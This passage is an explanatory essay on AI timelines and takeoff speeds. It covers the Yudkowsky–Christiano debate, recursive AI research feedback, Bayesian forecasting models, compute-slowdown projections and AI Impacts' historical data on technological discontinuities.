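Some inventions do nothing until the last part is in place. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that many improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. Each alone left the maximum yield at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Yudkowsky describes cascades, in which one advance makes others possible. Farming led to regular trade, then debt records, then writing. Farm surpluses also supported specialists who could spend their lives on one subject.

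Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, but only humans have been to the Moon. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the seven million years of that transition with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Its author admits that the comparison is very forced, but it shows why the example worries people.

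Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most influential reply in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay, Yudkowsky answered that such changes exist whatever evolution was selecting for, because it had still found a small change to a chimpanzee brain that worked across a huge range of new tasks.

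Hanson attributes the human advantage to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned. But he says that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, so his explanation involves a threshold too. Yudkowsky grants that a large part of the human advantage may be a one-time gain from language and shared knowledge, which an AI trained on human writing would not get again. But he doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all the important thresholds. Human evolution seems to show that large steps are possible, but we can't tell from one example how often they happen.

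### Investment and crude versions

Christiano's general argument for smooth progress is that before a very powerful AI, there will be a slightly worse one that would also be very valuable. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much to train one that could radically change the world. He therefore expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-third chance.

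In an invented example from AI Impacts, guns can fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fired at just under 500. Manufacturers should be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The speed of guns may then jump, but buyers get little more for their money than before. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, with a jump in explosive power for their weight but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

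Yudkowsky accepts that powerful systems have precursors, but he doesn't accept that the precursors are nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed of the finished one. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might do far less than 95% of what one with all 20 does.

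Christiano attributed DeepMind's earlier success at Go to how little anyone had spent on the problem before. DeepMind used a large team, whereas earlier efforts had sometimes consisted of a single programmer. He expected the technologies that lead to powerful AI to attract so much money that few gains of this kind would be left.

In 2021 Yudkowsky thought Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had appeared suddenly at a high level. Christiano considered it nearly useless and predicted that coding assistants would gradually become less bad. Spending on AI has grown enormously since then, and coding has gone more or less as Christiano expected. But money mostly smooths progress in directions companies already know how to pursue. If the missing part is an idea nobody has had, companies can hire more people to look for it, but they can't buy a cheap version of it before someone thinks of it.

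A long, smooth trend can depend on several separate advances arriving in time. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued in the discussion of Astral Codex Ten's essay that progress consists of stacked S-curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the trend continues only if another takes over. In Go, for example, the search methods used before AlphaGo had stagnated.

### AI that improves AI research

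An AI that does AI research could help build a better AI, which could then do the research better still. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. Its key number was $k$, the average number of neutrons one neutron leads to in the next round. If each improvement in AI leads to $k$ further improvements of equal size, and $k$ is below one, a single improvement eventually yields

$$1+k+k^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

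The total is 10 for $k=0.9$ and 100 for $k=0.99$, and it grows without limit for $k \geq 1$. A small change in the quality of AI researchers could therefore determine whether the process stops or keeps growing.

A feedback loop in AI research might still grow slowly. The Chicago reactor reached $k=1.0006$ in 1942 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky calculates that if all of them had come out at once, the same $k$ would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Long experiments and the production of new chips could cause similar delays in AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case where better software alone keeps the loop going on a constant amount of hardware, with no wait for new chips.

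Christiano answers that mediocre self-improvers come before great ones. Tools that help researchers a little are already part of the self-improvement loop, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes how they might gradually take over the work. Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. The autumn 2026 estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast fits Christiano's account better, since it describes a partial speed-up while people still do much of the research.

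AI Impacts notes that the feedback loop isn't strictly a source of discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. Feedback loops are also common and rarely become fast enough to dominate anything. But gradual acceleration can still produce very fast progress in calendar time. Christiano himself sketched a case in which AI doubles the speed of research, doubles it again after six months, and again three months later. Forecasters would then be seeing a change of pace, so the usual caution about reading too much into one big step wouldn't apply.

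### The rest of AI Impacts' list

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a discontinuity near AGI and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. Several of the arguments concern the moment when the first AGI exists. Developers could immediately copy it onto many machines, especially if training it had required far more computation than running it. But all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, yet on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore enlarges a jump in progress only when the new software is already much better than what it replaces.

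The first AGI might also already be very good at something nobody had measured before, just as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that if the ability mattered, people would already have been pursuing the same end by other means, and the jump would show up in a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

Another argument is that passing human ability could be a threshold in itself, since humans do most of the world's valuable work. But people differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them on different tasks at different times. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether there was a discontinuity with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned several games, and thought that one case wouldn't be much evidence about the rest of AI.

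Most of these replies argue that other technologies share the feature and seldom jump. The whole list therefore depends on how often technologies have jumped in the past, which AI Impacts hadn't finished measuring when it wrote the page. The replies also address large discontinuities, and do much less to rule out a step worth two or three years of progress.

### Random arrivals

A simple model shows what lumpiness does to a timeline. Advances arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so small ones are the most common. The average yearly gain is $\lambda\mu$, and the standard deviation of the yearly gain is

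$$\sqrt{2\lambda\mu^2}.$$

Progress averages 10 units a year whether there are ten advances a year of average size 1 or one advance every two years of average size 20. The milestone is 60 units away, as in the earlier example.

| | Ten small advances a year | One large advance every two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of yearly gain | 4.5 | 20 |
| Chance of no advance in three years | almost zero | 22% |
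| Milestone within three years | under 0.1% | 17% |
| Median time to milestone | about 6 years | about 7 years |
| Milestone still missing after nine years | 1% | 36% |
| Milestone still missing after twelve years | almost zero | 20% |

Lumpiness makes both very early and very late arrival much more likely, so it equally supports forecasters who worry about the next three years and those who expect a long stall. The average time to the milestone also rises from 6.1 years to 8, even though the average pace is the same, because the last advance overshoots the milestone. With large advances, the index ends up 20 units past it on average, so AI would arrive later on average but well above the level people had been waiting for.

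In this model, the average wait for the next large advance is always two years, no matter how long ago the last one came. Each large advance is therefore a level jump rather than the early arrival of progress that was expected later.

Progress could be lumpy even if Hanson is right that most of the value comes from small innovations. Suppose small advances supply 8 of the 10 units of progress a year, and one large advance every ten years supplies the other 2. The standard deviation of the yearly gain is then 9.8, more than twice what it would be with small advances alone, because the large advances account for more than four fifths of the variance.

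## Repeated surprises and the chance that a sub-problem stalls

In the model of random arrivals, the average rate of large advances was known. In practice a forecaster has to learn the rate from a handful of advances, so a run of them should raise her estimate and a stretch without any should lower it.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe what she believes about the rate. It has two parameters, which work like a record of past observations: $a$ breakthroughs seen in $b$ years. Her estimate of the rate is $a/b$. If she then sees $k$ breakthroughs in $n$ years, it becomes

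$$\frac{a+k}{b+n}.$$

Suppose she starts with $a=2$ and $b=4$, or 0.5 breakthroughs a year. If there are three breakthroughs in the next two years, her estimate rises to 5/6, or 0.83 a year. If there are none, it falls to 2/6, or 0.33. The two busy years alone would suggest a rate of 1.5, but she moves only a third of the way there because her starting belief counts as much as four years of evidence, and she has only two years of new evidence. If her starting belief had counted as much as forty years of evidence, the same three breakthroughs would have raised her estimate from 0.5 to only 0.55.

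Her probability of a stall, meaning no breakthrough in the next $n$ years, is $(b/(b+n))^a$. For a three-year stall, this was 33% at the start. It fell to 13% after the three breakthroughs, but would have risen to 44% after two years with none. If she treated the new rate of 0.83 as certain, she would get 8%, which is too low because the busy years may just have been lucky.

### Surprises with a common cause

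All this depends on counting breakthroughs correctly. If the three advances were one advance that showed up in three places, she has seen one breakthrough in two years, and her estimate is 3/6, the same value she started with.

Claude Mythos Preview's high scores on dozens of benchmarks may have been a single surprise. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, favours the explanation that Todd had considered, one unusually large training run. In the two months after that model, Anthropic's models went back to improving at about their old rate, which fits this explanation, though Wiblin admits that two data points are too few to settle the question.

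There is a formula for how much correlated evidence is worth. Suppose a forecaster has made $n$ forecasts, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. Their average tells her as much about her own bias as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors would. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many benchmarks she adds, she can't get past $1/\rho$, which here is two.

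### The slowest sub-problem

A breakthrough brings a milestone closer only if the milestone was waiting for it. Suppose the milestone requires three sub-problems, and researchers work on all of them at once. Each has a constant chance per year of being solved, and the expected times are 3, 3 and 15 years. To get the expected time until the last one falls, add the three times, subtract the expected time to the first solution in each pair, and add back the expected time to the first solution of all three:

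$$3+3+15-1.5-2.5-2.5+1.4\approx 15.9\text{ years}.$$

Suppose researchers solve both of the easier sub-problems today. These two breakthroughs shorten the expected wait by less than one year, to 15 years. But if researchers also learn from the solutions that the remaining sub-problem is half as hard as they had thought, the expected wait falls to 7.5 years.

| | Expected wait | Chance within five years |
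| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing solved | 15.9 years | 19% |
| Two solved, no news about the third | 15 years | 28% |
| Two solved, third half as hard | 7.5 years | 49% |

The average understates the effect of the two solutions, even if they provide no evidence about the third sub-problem. They raise the chance of reaching the milestone within five years by half, because an early solution to the hard sub-problem would no longer have to wait for the others. Still, most of the possible gain comes from what we can learn from them about the remaining sub-problem.

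Repeated surprises could also be evidence that the remaining sub-problem is harder. Researchers tend to solve easy problems first, and if a method solves two problems but makes no progress on a third, the third may be of a different kind. If the forecaster thinks the remaining sub-problem is equally likely to be half as hard or twice as hard, her expected wait rises from 15 years to almost 19, but the chance of a solution within five years also rises, from 28% to 32%. People could reasonably say that her timeline has become either longer or shorter.

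Wiblin considers it an open question how much reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks, such as coding, improves current AI at messier work, such as running a business. If it helps a lot, rapid progress in coding is good evidence about progress in messier work. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at coding and remain mediocre at open-ended projects. He says the public knows little about how large this effect is, though AI companies may know more from their own experiments.

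Solving one sub-problem can also directly speed up work on another. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, replied that he and Patel hardly disagreed about the first date. But he expected that AI able to do the taxes would also be a superb programmer, so it would speed up research, and AI would learn on the job later that year. Their forecasts for learning on the job are four years apart almost entirely because of this link between the sub-problems.

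Solving the hard sub-problem may also turn out to be unnecessary, a possibility Kokotajlo left open for continual learning. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best humans do, because companies can make up for slow learning with more data and computing power. Forecasters should be at least as unsure about which sub-problems need solving as about how long each one will take.

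### Whether current methods are enough

A simple model can hold both ideas, that surprises should shorten a timeline and that one missing piece could hold everything up. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Either current methods suffice, in which case the milestone has a median wait of three years, or it needs a separate breakthrough, in which case it has a 4% chance of arriving each year. The forecaster gives the first hypothesis 40%. Her probability of the milestone within five years is

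$$0.4\times 68.5\%+0.6\times 18.5\%\approx 38\%.$$

Then AI does something surprising that was twice as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. This raises her probability that they suffice from 40% to 57%, and the five-year probability to 47%. A month later, another company's model does much the same thing with much the same method. This second surprise would also have had a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own, but after the first it was partly expected, so its ratio is only 1.2. The five-year probability rises to 49%. If she had treated the two surprises as independent, it would have risen to 55%.

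| | Current methods suffice | Milestone within five years | Still missing after twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 40% | 38% | 27% |
| After one surprise | 57% | 47% | 20% |
| After a second, partly redundant surprise | 62% | 49% | 18% |
| After five years with neither surprise nor milestone | 20% | 29% | 35% |

(In the last row, the five and twenty years run from the new date.)

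After the two surprises, there is still an 18% chance that the milestone is more than twenty years away. More surprises of the same kind would lower that chance, but even certainty that current methods suffice would raise the probability of reaching the milestone within five years only to 69%. To raise it further, she would need evidence that current methods will reach the milestone in less than three years.

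A year without the milestone is also evidence, though weak, that a breakthrough is missing. Such a year has a probability of 79% if current methods suffice and 96% if a breakthrough is missing. It would take more than three and a half such years to cancel a surprise with a likelihood ratio of 2. Five of them lower the probability that current methods suffice from 40% to 20%. Her median was about eight years away at the start, and after five years of waiting it is another twelve years away.

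A surprise favours current methods when people who thought a breakthrough was still needed would have bet against it. By this standard, the sudden usefulness of coding agents at the end of 2025 was fairly good evidence for current methods. Wiblin recalls that many people had thought agents would remain unreliable until somebody solved continual learning or made some other major change to the architecture. As far as he could tell, nobody had done so. Companies used more computing power and more reinforcement learning, and agents made few enough mistakes to become useful.

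But the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for someone who believed all along that coding agents would work and that full automation of research would still need a breakthrough. Wiblin didn't change his timeline when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026, because he had already expected AI to be very good at mathematics. He counted AI's poor record at running real shops as evidence for a later date. After weighing everything he had seen in the first half of 2026, he moved his timeline about one year earlier.

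### "Forecasts were too slow, so shorten them further"

People often argue that AI keeps beating forecasts, so the true date is probably earlier than whatever the current forecast is. This argument has some merit, because a forecaster who has underestimated progress many times may have a bias and should correct for it.

How much a forecaster should correct for her average error depends on how many independent errors she has made. Suppose that, before checking her record, she thinks her bias could easily be as large as the random error in a single forecast. After ten independent errors, she should correct for 91% of her average error. After ten errors with a correlation of 0.5, which are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, she should correct for about 65%. Many forecasts about AI resolve in the same year and depend on the same few models, so the smaller correction seems closer to the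 truth.

She should also make the correction only once, because her new forecast already accounts for the previous ones being too slow. If she kept applying it, she would shorten each new forecast until she expected the milestone tomorrow. Forecasts can also be too early, as Greenblatt's was in 2025, when he revised it after progress was fast but still slower than he had expected.

In a March 2026 comment that Wiblin quotes, Paul Christiano wrote that AI was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. He presumably meant that he had given progress this fast about a 10% chance. A good forecaster should see a result like that one time in ten, so it isn't much evidence that his method was biased. But it does make the faster scenarios he had already allowed for more likely. Christiano added that there are no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI *isn't*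 coming soon.

People who make similar benchmark forecasts can also disagree about when milestones will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. This makes sense if they mainly disagree about how much benchmarks matter. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, could predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. A forecaster whose benchmark predictions were too slow must still decide how much of that error applies to their milestone forecast.

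### Multiplying many required steps

The opposite argument is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example is Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms by 2043, 40% that AI would then learn quickly enough, 16% that it would cost less than $25 an hour to run, 60% that someone would build cheap and capable robots, and 46% that chip and power production would grow enough.

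Those five numbers multiply to about 1%. Allowing for delays from regulation, from AI itself, and from wars, pandemics and economic depressions reduced the estimate to 0.4%. None of the individual probabilities was below 16%.

Multiplying probabilities is the right method when every step is necessary. The 19% in the table of three sub-problems is the product of the chances of solving each one within five years. Christiano's main objection in the discussion of the estimate was that many of these steps aren't separate requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more intelligent AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to claiming that the sum of five normally distributed quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above its mean, because each of the five has to be above its own mean. The correct chance is 1 in 2, since a high value of one can make up for a low value of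 another.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer replied that they had used conditional probabilities, estimating each step's chance on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Christiano said this didn't answer his objection, and I think he was right. If the five quantities are independent, the chance that each is above its mean is still one half after conditioning on the others, so the product is still 1 in 32. Conditioning makes the multiplication correct, but it doesn't fix the estimate if the steps didn't all have to succeed.

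They also disputed Christiano's reading of the delays. Their 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and they thought most wars would not. Christiano answered that war was then one of many considerations that lengthen timelines, and that a fair list would also include those that shorten them. Both sides eventually agreed that they differed most on how much AI would speed up its own development. Christiano wrote that automating research would "radically shorten timelines to AGI", and a list of steps estimated mostly at the pace of human research would miss this.

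Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. People forget to condition on earlier steps, overlook other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

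A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a candidate faces six stages. There is a 25% chance that he is strong and passes each stage with probability 95%, and a 75% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 35%. Before he starts, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%. His chance of passing all six is 18.5%, nearly all of it from the case where he is strong, but multiplying six 50% chances together gives only 1.6%. After he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is 86%.

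Sub-problems in AI may well be like this. If one underlying method solves most of them, solving four out of six makes the last two much more likely to be solved. A forecaster who only imagines four successes probably won't raise her probabilities for the last two as much as she would after seeing those successes. Yudkowsky thinks this adjustment is the hardest part to get right.

Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman objected that he had used conditional probabilities and had considered other routes. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the discussion recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

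The method seems sound, and a very low answer is a reason to check for routes to AGI that the ten steps leave out. If there is even a 5% chance of reaching AGI by 2043 through such a route, the answer rises from 0.4% to more than 5%, and the ten estimates contribute little of that total.

### This decade or much later

In the two-hypothesis model, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next year falls from 10.7% at the start to 7.4% after five years without it and 5.5% after ten. The chance falls only because the forecaster becomes more confident that something is missing, not because anything in the world has slowed down.

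Patel expects a real slowdown as well. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay he summed up his view of AGI as "this decade or bust", by which he meant a lower probability per year after 2030. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold each year. He argued that this growth can't continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers will already have found many of the easy improvements.

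Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms $A$. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$ describes how much more experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate $g$, algorithms soon settle into growing at the rate $(\lambda/\beta)g$. If training compute also grows at the rate $g$, the time horizon grows at

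$$\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Better algorithms don't make up for the slowdown, because they come from experiments that slow down too.

This requires $\gamma$ to stay constant. To check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family shared algorithms and differed only in compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after the researchers corrected for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They call the evidence consistent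 with their model but not decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because AI is further from that milestone when the slowdown begins.

The model assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out the feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve software on a fixed amount of hardware. The model's results would also hold if labour mattered but grew and slowed together with compute, but not if AI suddenly made research labour abundant and the extra labour helped a lot. I therefore read the model's dates as a forecast for the case where AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research before about 2028.

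It is less certain that compute growth will slow on that schedule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in September 2025 that larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one round earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate, and a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, since xAI had built a very large data centre in 122 days.

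Longer training runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. The trend reaches that limit around 2027. Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips.

So far the leading companies haven't slowed much. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. It also found that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

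Leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while, as they take a larger share of it. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the total in 2025. If their compute grew 3.5 times a year and the total grew 2.5 times, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about four years, or around 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other companies want chips too. Wiblin expects a similar limit around 2030, when the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip and memory production that it can't divert much more from phones and computers.

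According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the main trends could feasibly continue until 2030, which is compatible with a slowdown soon afterwards. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold in four years. Wiblin puts the long-run fall in the price of computing at around 30% a year. At that rate, if companies stopped increasing their budgets, another 160-fold increase would take about fourteen years. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

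Suppose that in the two-hypothesis model, the yearly chance of the milestone halves after four years under both hypotheses. The five-year probability falls only from 38% to 36%. But the median moves from about eight years to about twelve, and the chance that the milestone has not been reached after twenty years rises from 27% to 39%. A forecaster can therefore agree with Patel about the slowdown and still think AGI is quite likely in the next few years.

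Erdil is more pessimistic. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he extrapolates AI's economic impact and gets about a decade until AI can do all remote work, but he expects the trend to slow. He doubts that AI researchers could make up for the slowdown, because they would lack real-world data and compute for experiments. In his view, the compute shortage and the missing abilities are correlated obstacles, so together they should make very late dates more likely than either would alone.

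### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasters should respond to this disagreement with a very wide distribution. Well-informed people give medians decades apart, and a forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that those who disagree with her are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. Most of the experts have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his short timelines, at one point put only 27% on AI matching top experts by 2028, his single most likely year, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

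Ord's median estimate is 2038, according to a summary of his 2026 interview with Wiblin, though he adds that "we don't know". The estimate is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that at least doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His middle 80% range is from three to a hundred years.

A forecaster could build such a distribution by averaging several experts' forecasts. It would then behave like the two-hypothesis model, with each expert as a hypothesis, and she should shift weight towards the experts who predict better. Epoch AI's comparison for 2025 gave her almost no reason to shift weight, since people with short and long timelines had predicted about equally well. A wide distribution can therefore stay wide through several years of surprising progress if the progress surprises everyone about equally.

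The experts' views aren't independent, either, because many of them read the same essays and watch the same benchmarks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. But when people who have seen the same evidence disagree, that's a fairly good sign that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Ord doesn't think uncertainty lets people pick whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. A substantial chance of an early date doesn't make slow projects pointless, either. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were 49%, as in the model after two surprises, the book would keep about half.

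## How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts rejected most of the arguments for a sudden jump to AGI, usually because other technologies share the same features and seldom jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

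Researchers at AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions, gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for abrupt graphs. They then looked for metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had available data. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. To extrapolate each trend, they used the average pace between two earlier records, and they usually didn't look for a curve that fitted better than a straight line or an exponential.

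Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a robust jump of over a century. Only five of the 53 lesser events were robust. The other 48 were in trends too noisy, short or patchy for a departure to mean much. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected a more careful study to add or remove at most three of the ten large events.

### Three jumps and what followed them

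A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest such temperature on record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when a new kind of ceramic reached 35 K. Physicists had thought that theory ruled out anything much above 30 K. In 1987 another ceramic reached 93 K. That 58 K increase would have taken 141 years at the old pace but took one, which put the record 140 years ahead of the old trend.

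By 1993 the record was 133 K, after rising almost 7 K a year since the jump. The record at ordinary pressure then stayed there until 2026, when physicists reached 151 K. Had the earlier pace continued, there would have been room-temperature superconductors by about 2017. The average gain since 1993 is about half a kelvin a year, close to the pace before 1986. But records under high pressure kept rising, to 164 K and later above 200 K, as *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching* notes. AI Impacts found a lasting rise in the pace to 5.7 K a year, using a series that ends in 2015 with one of these high-pressure materials. Whether the discovery looks like a lasting change of pace or a short burst followed by a stall therefore depends on whether high-pressure records count.

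Nuclear weapons made a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the energy of TNT per kilogram to twice as much, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, which added eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other ways of fitting the earlier trend still give more than 3,000. No intermediate explosive could have made the jump smaller. Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy by mass as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between.

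The price of explosive energy shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. In 1946, getting the same energy from an additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. Cheaper and much larger nuclear weapons came later.

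The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall. Over the previous seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structures had grown from 5 metres to 13. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* calculates that the pyramid was a jump of about 9,000 years of progress on the earlier trend. Within about a century the Egyptians reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Height records probably depend on what rulers want to pay for as much as on what builders can do.

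| Event | Jump in years | New record as a multiple of the old | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, height | 9,000 | 4.8 | More than doubled in a century, then almost flat for 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern*, weight of ships | 400 | about 5 | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, speed | 351 | about 4 | Nearly tripled in 26 years |
| Nuclear weapons, energy per kilogram | 7,000 | about 2,000 | Largest explosions grew a thousandfold within ten years |
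| 93 K superconductor, temperature | 140 | 2.7 | Fast for six years, then flat for 33 at ordinary pressure |

The size of a jump in years depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But warships seem to have been growing hyperbolically, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built and 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest one standing. The all-time record had hardly moved since the pyramids, so almost any large gain on it would have been thousands of years ahead of the trend.

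People could have predicted some jumps by watching a narrower trend. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic, so the transatlantic speed record reflected all of that progress at once. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast a leap once rockets had the range.

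### Do jumps lead to faster progress?

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore be a sign of further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 had a sharp change of pace at the same time as a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had one. If this pattern holds for AI, a forecaster should consider a change of pace more likely after a jump.

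Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts measures jumps. When progress in superconductors sped up from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year, each year at the new pace equaled 14 years at the old one. The first year would have counted as a 13-year jump even if progress had been smooth from then on. With several years between records, the apparent jump would have been larger.

The pace of progress can also change without a jump that AI Impacts would count. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no record was ten years ahead of the straight line through the whole series. A faster pace may also be temporary. It lasted six years for superconductors at ordinary pressure and about a hundred for pyramids, so a forecaster who sees progress speed up still has to estimate how long the new method can keep improving.

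### Choosing cases that looked like jumps

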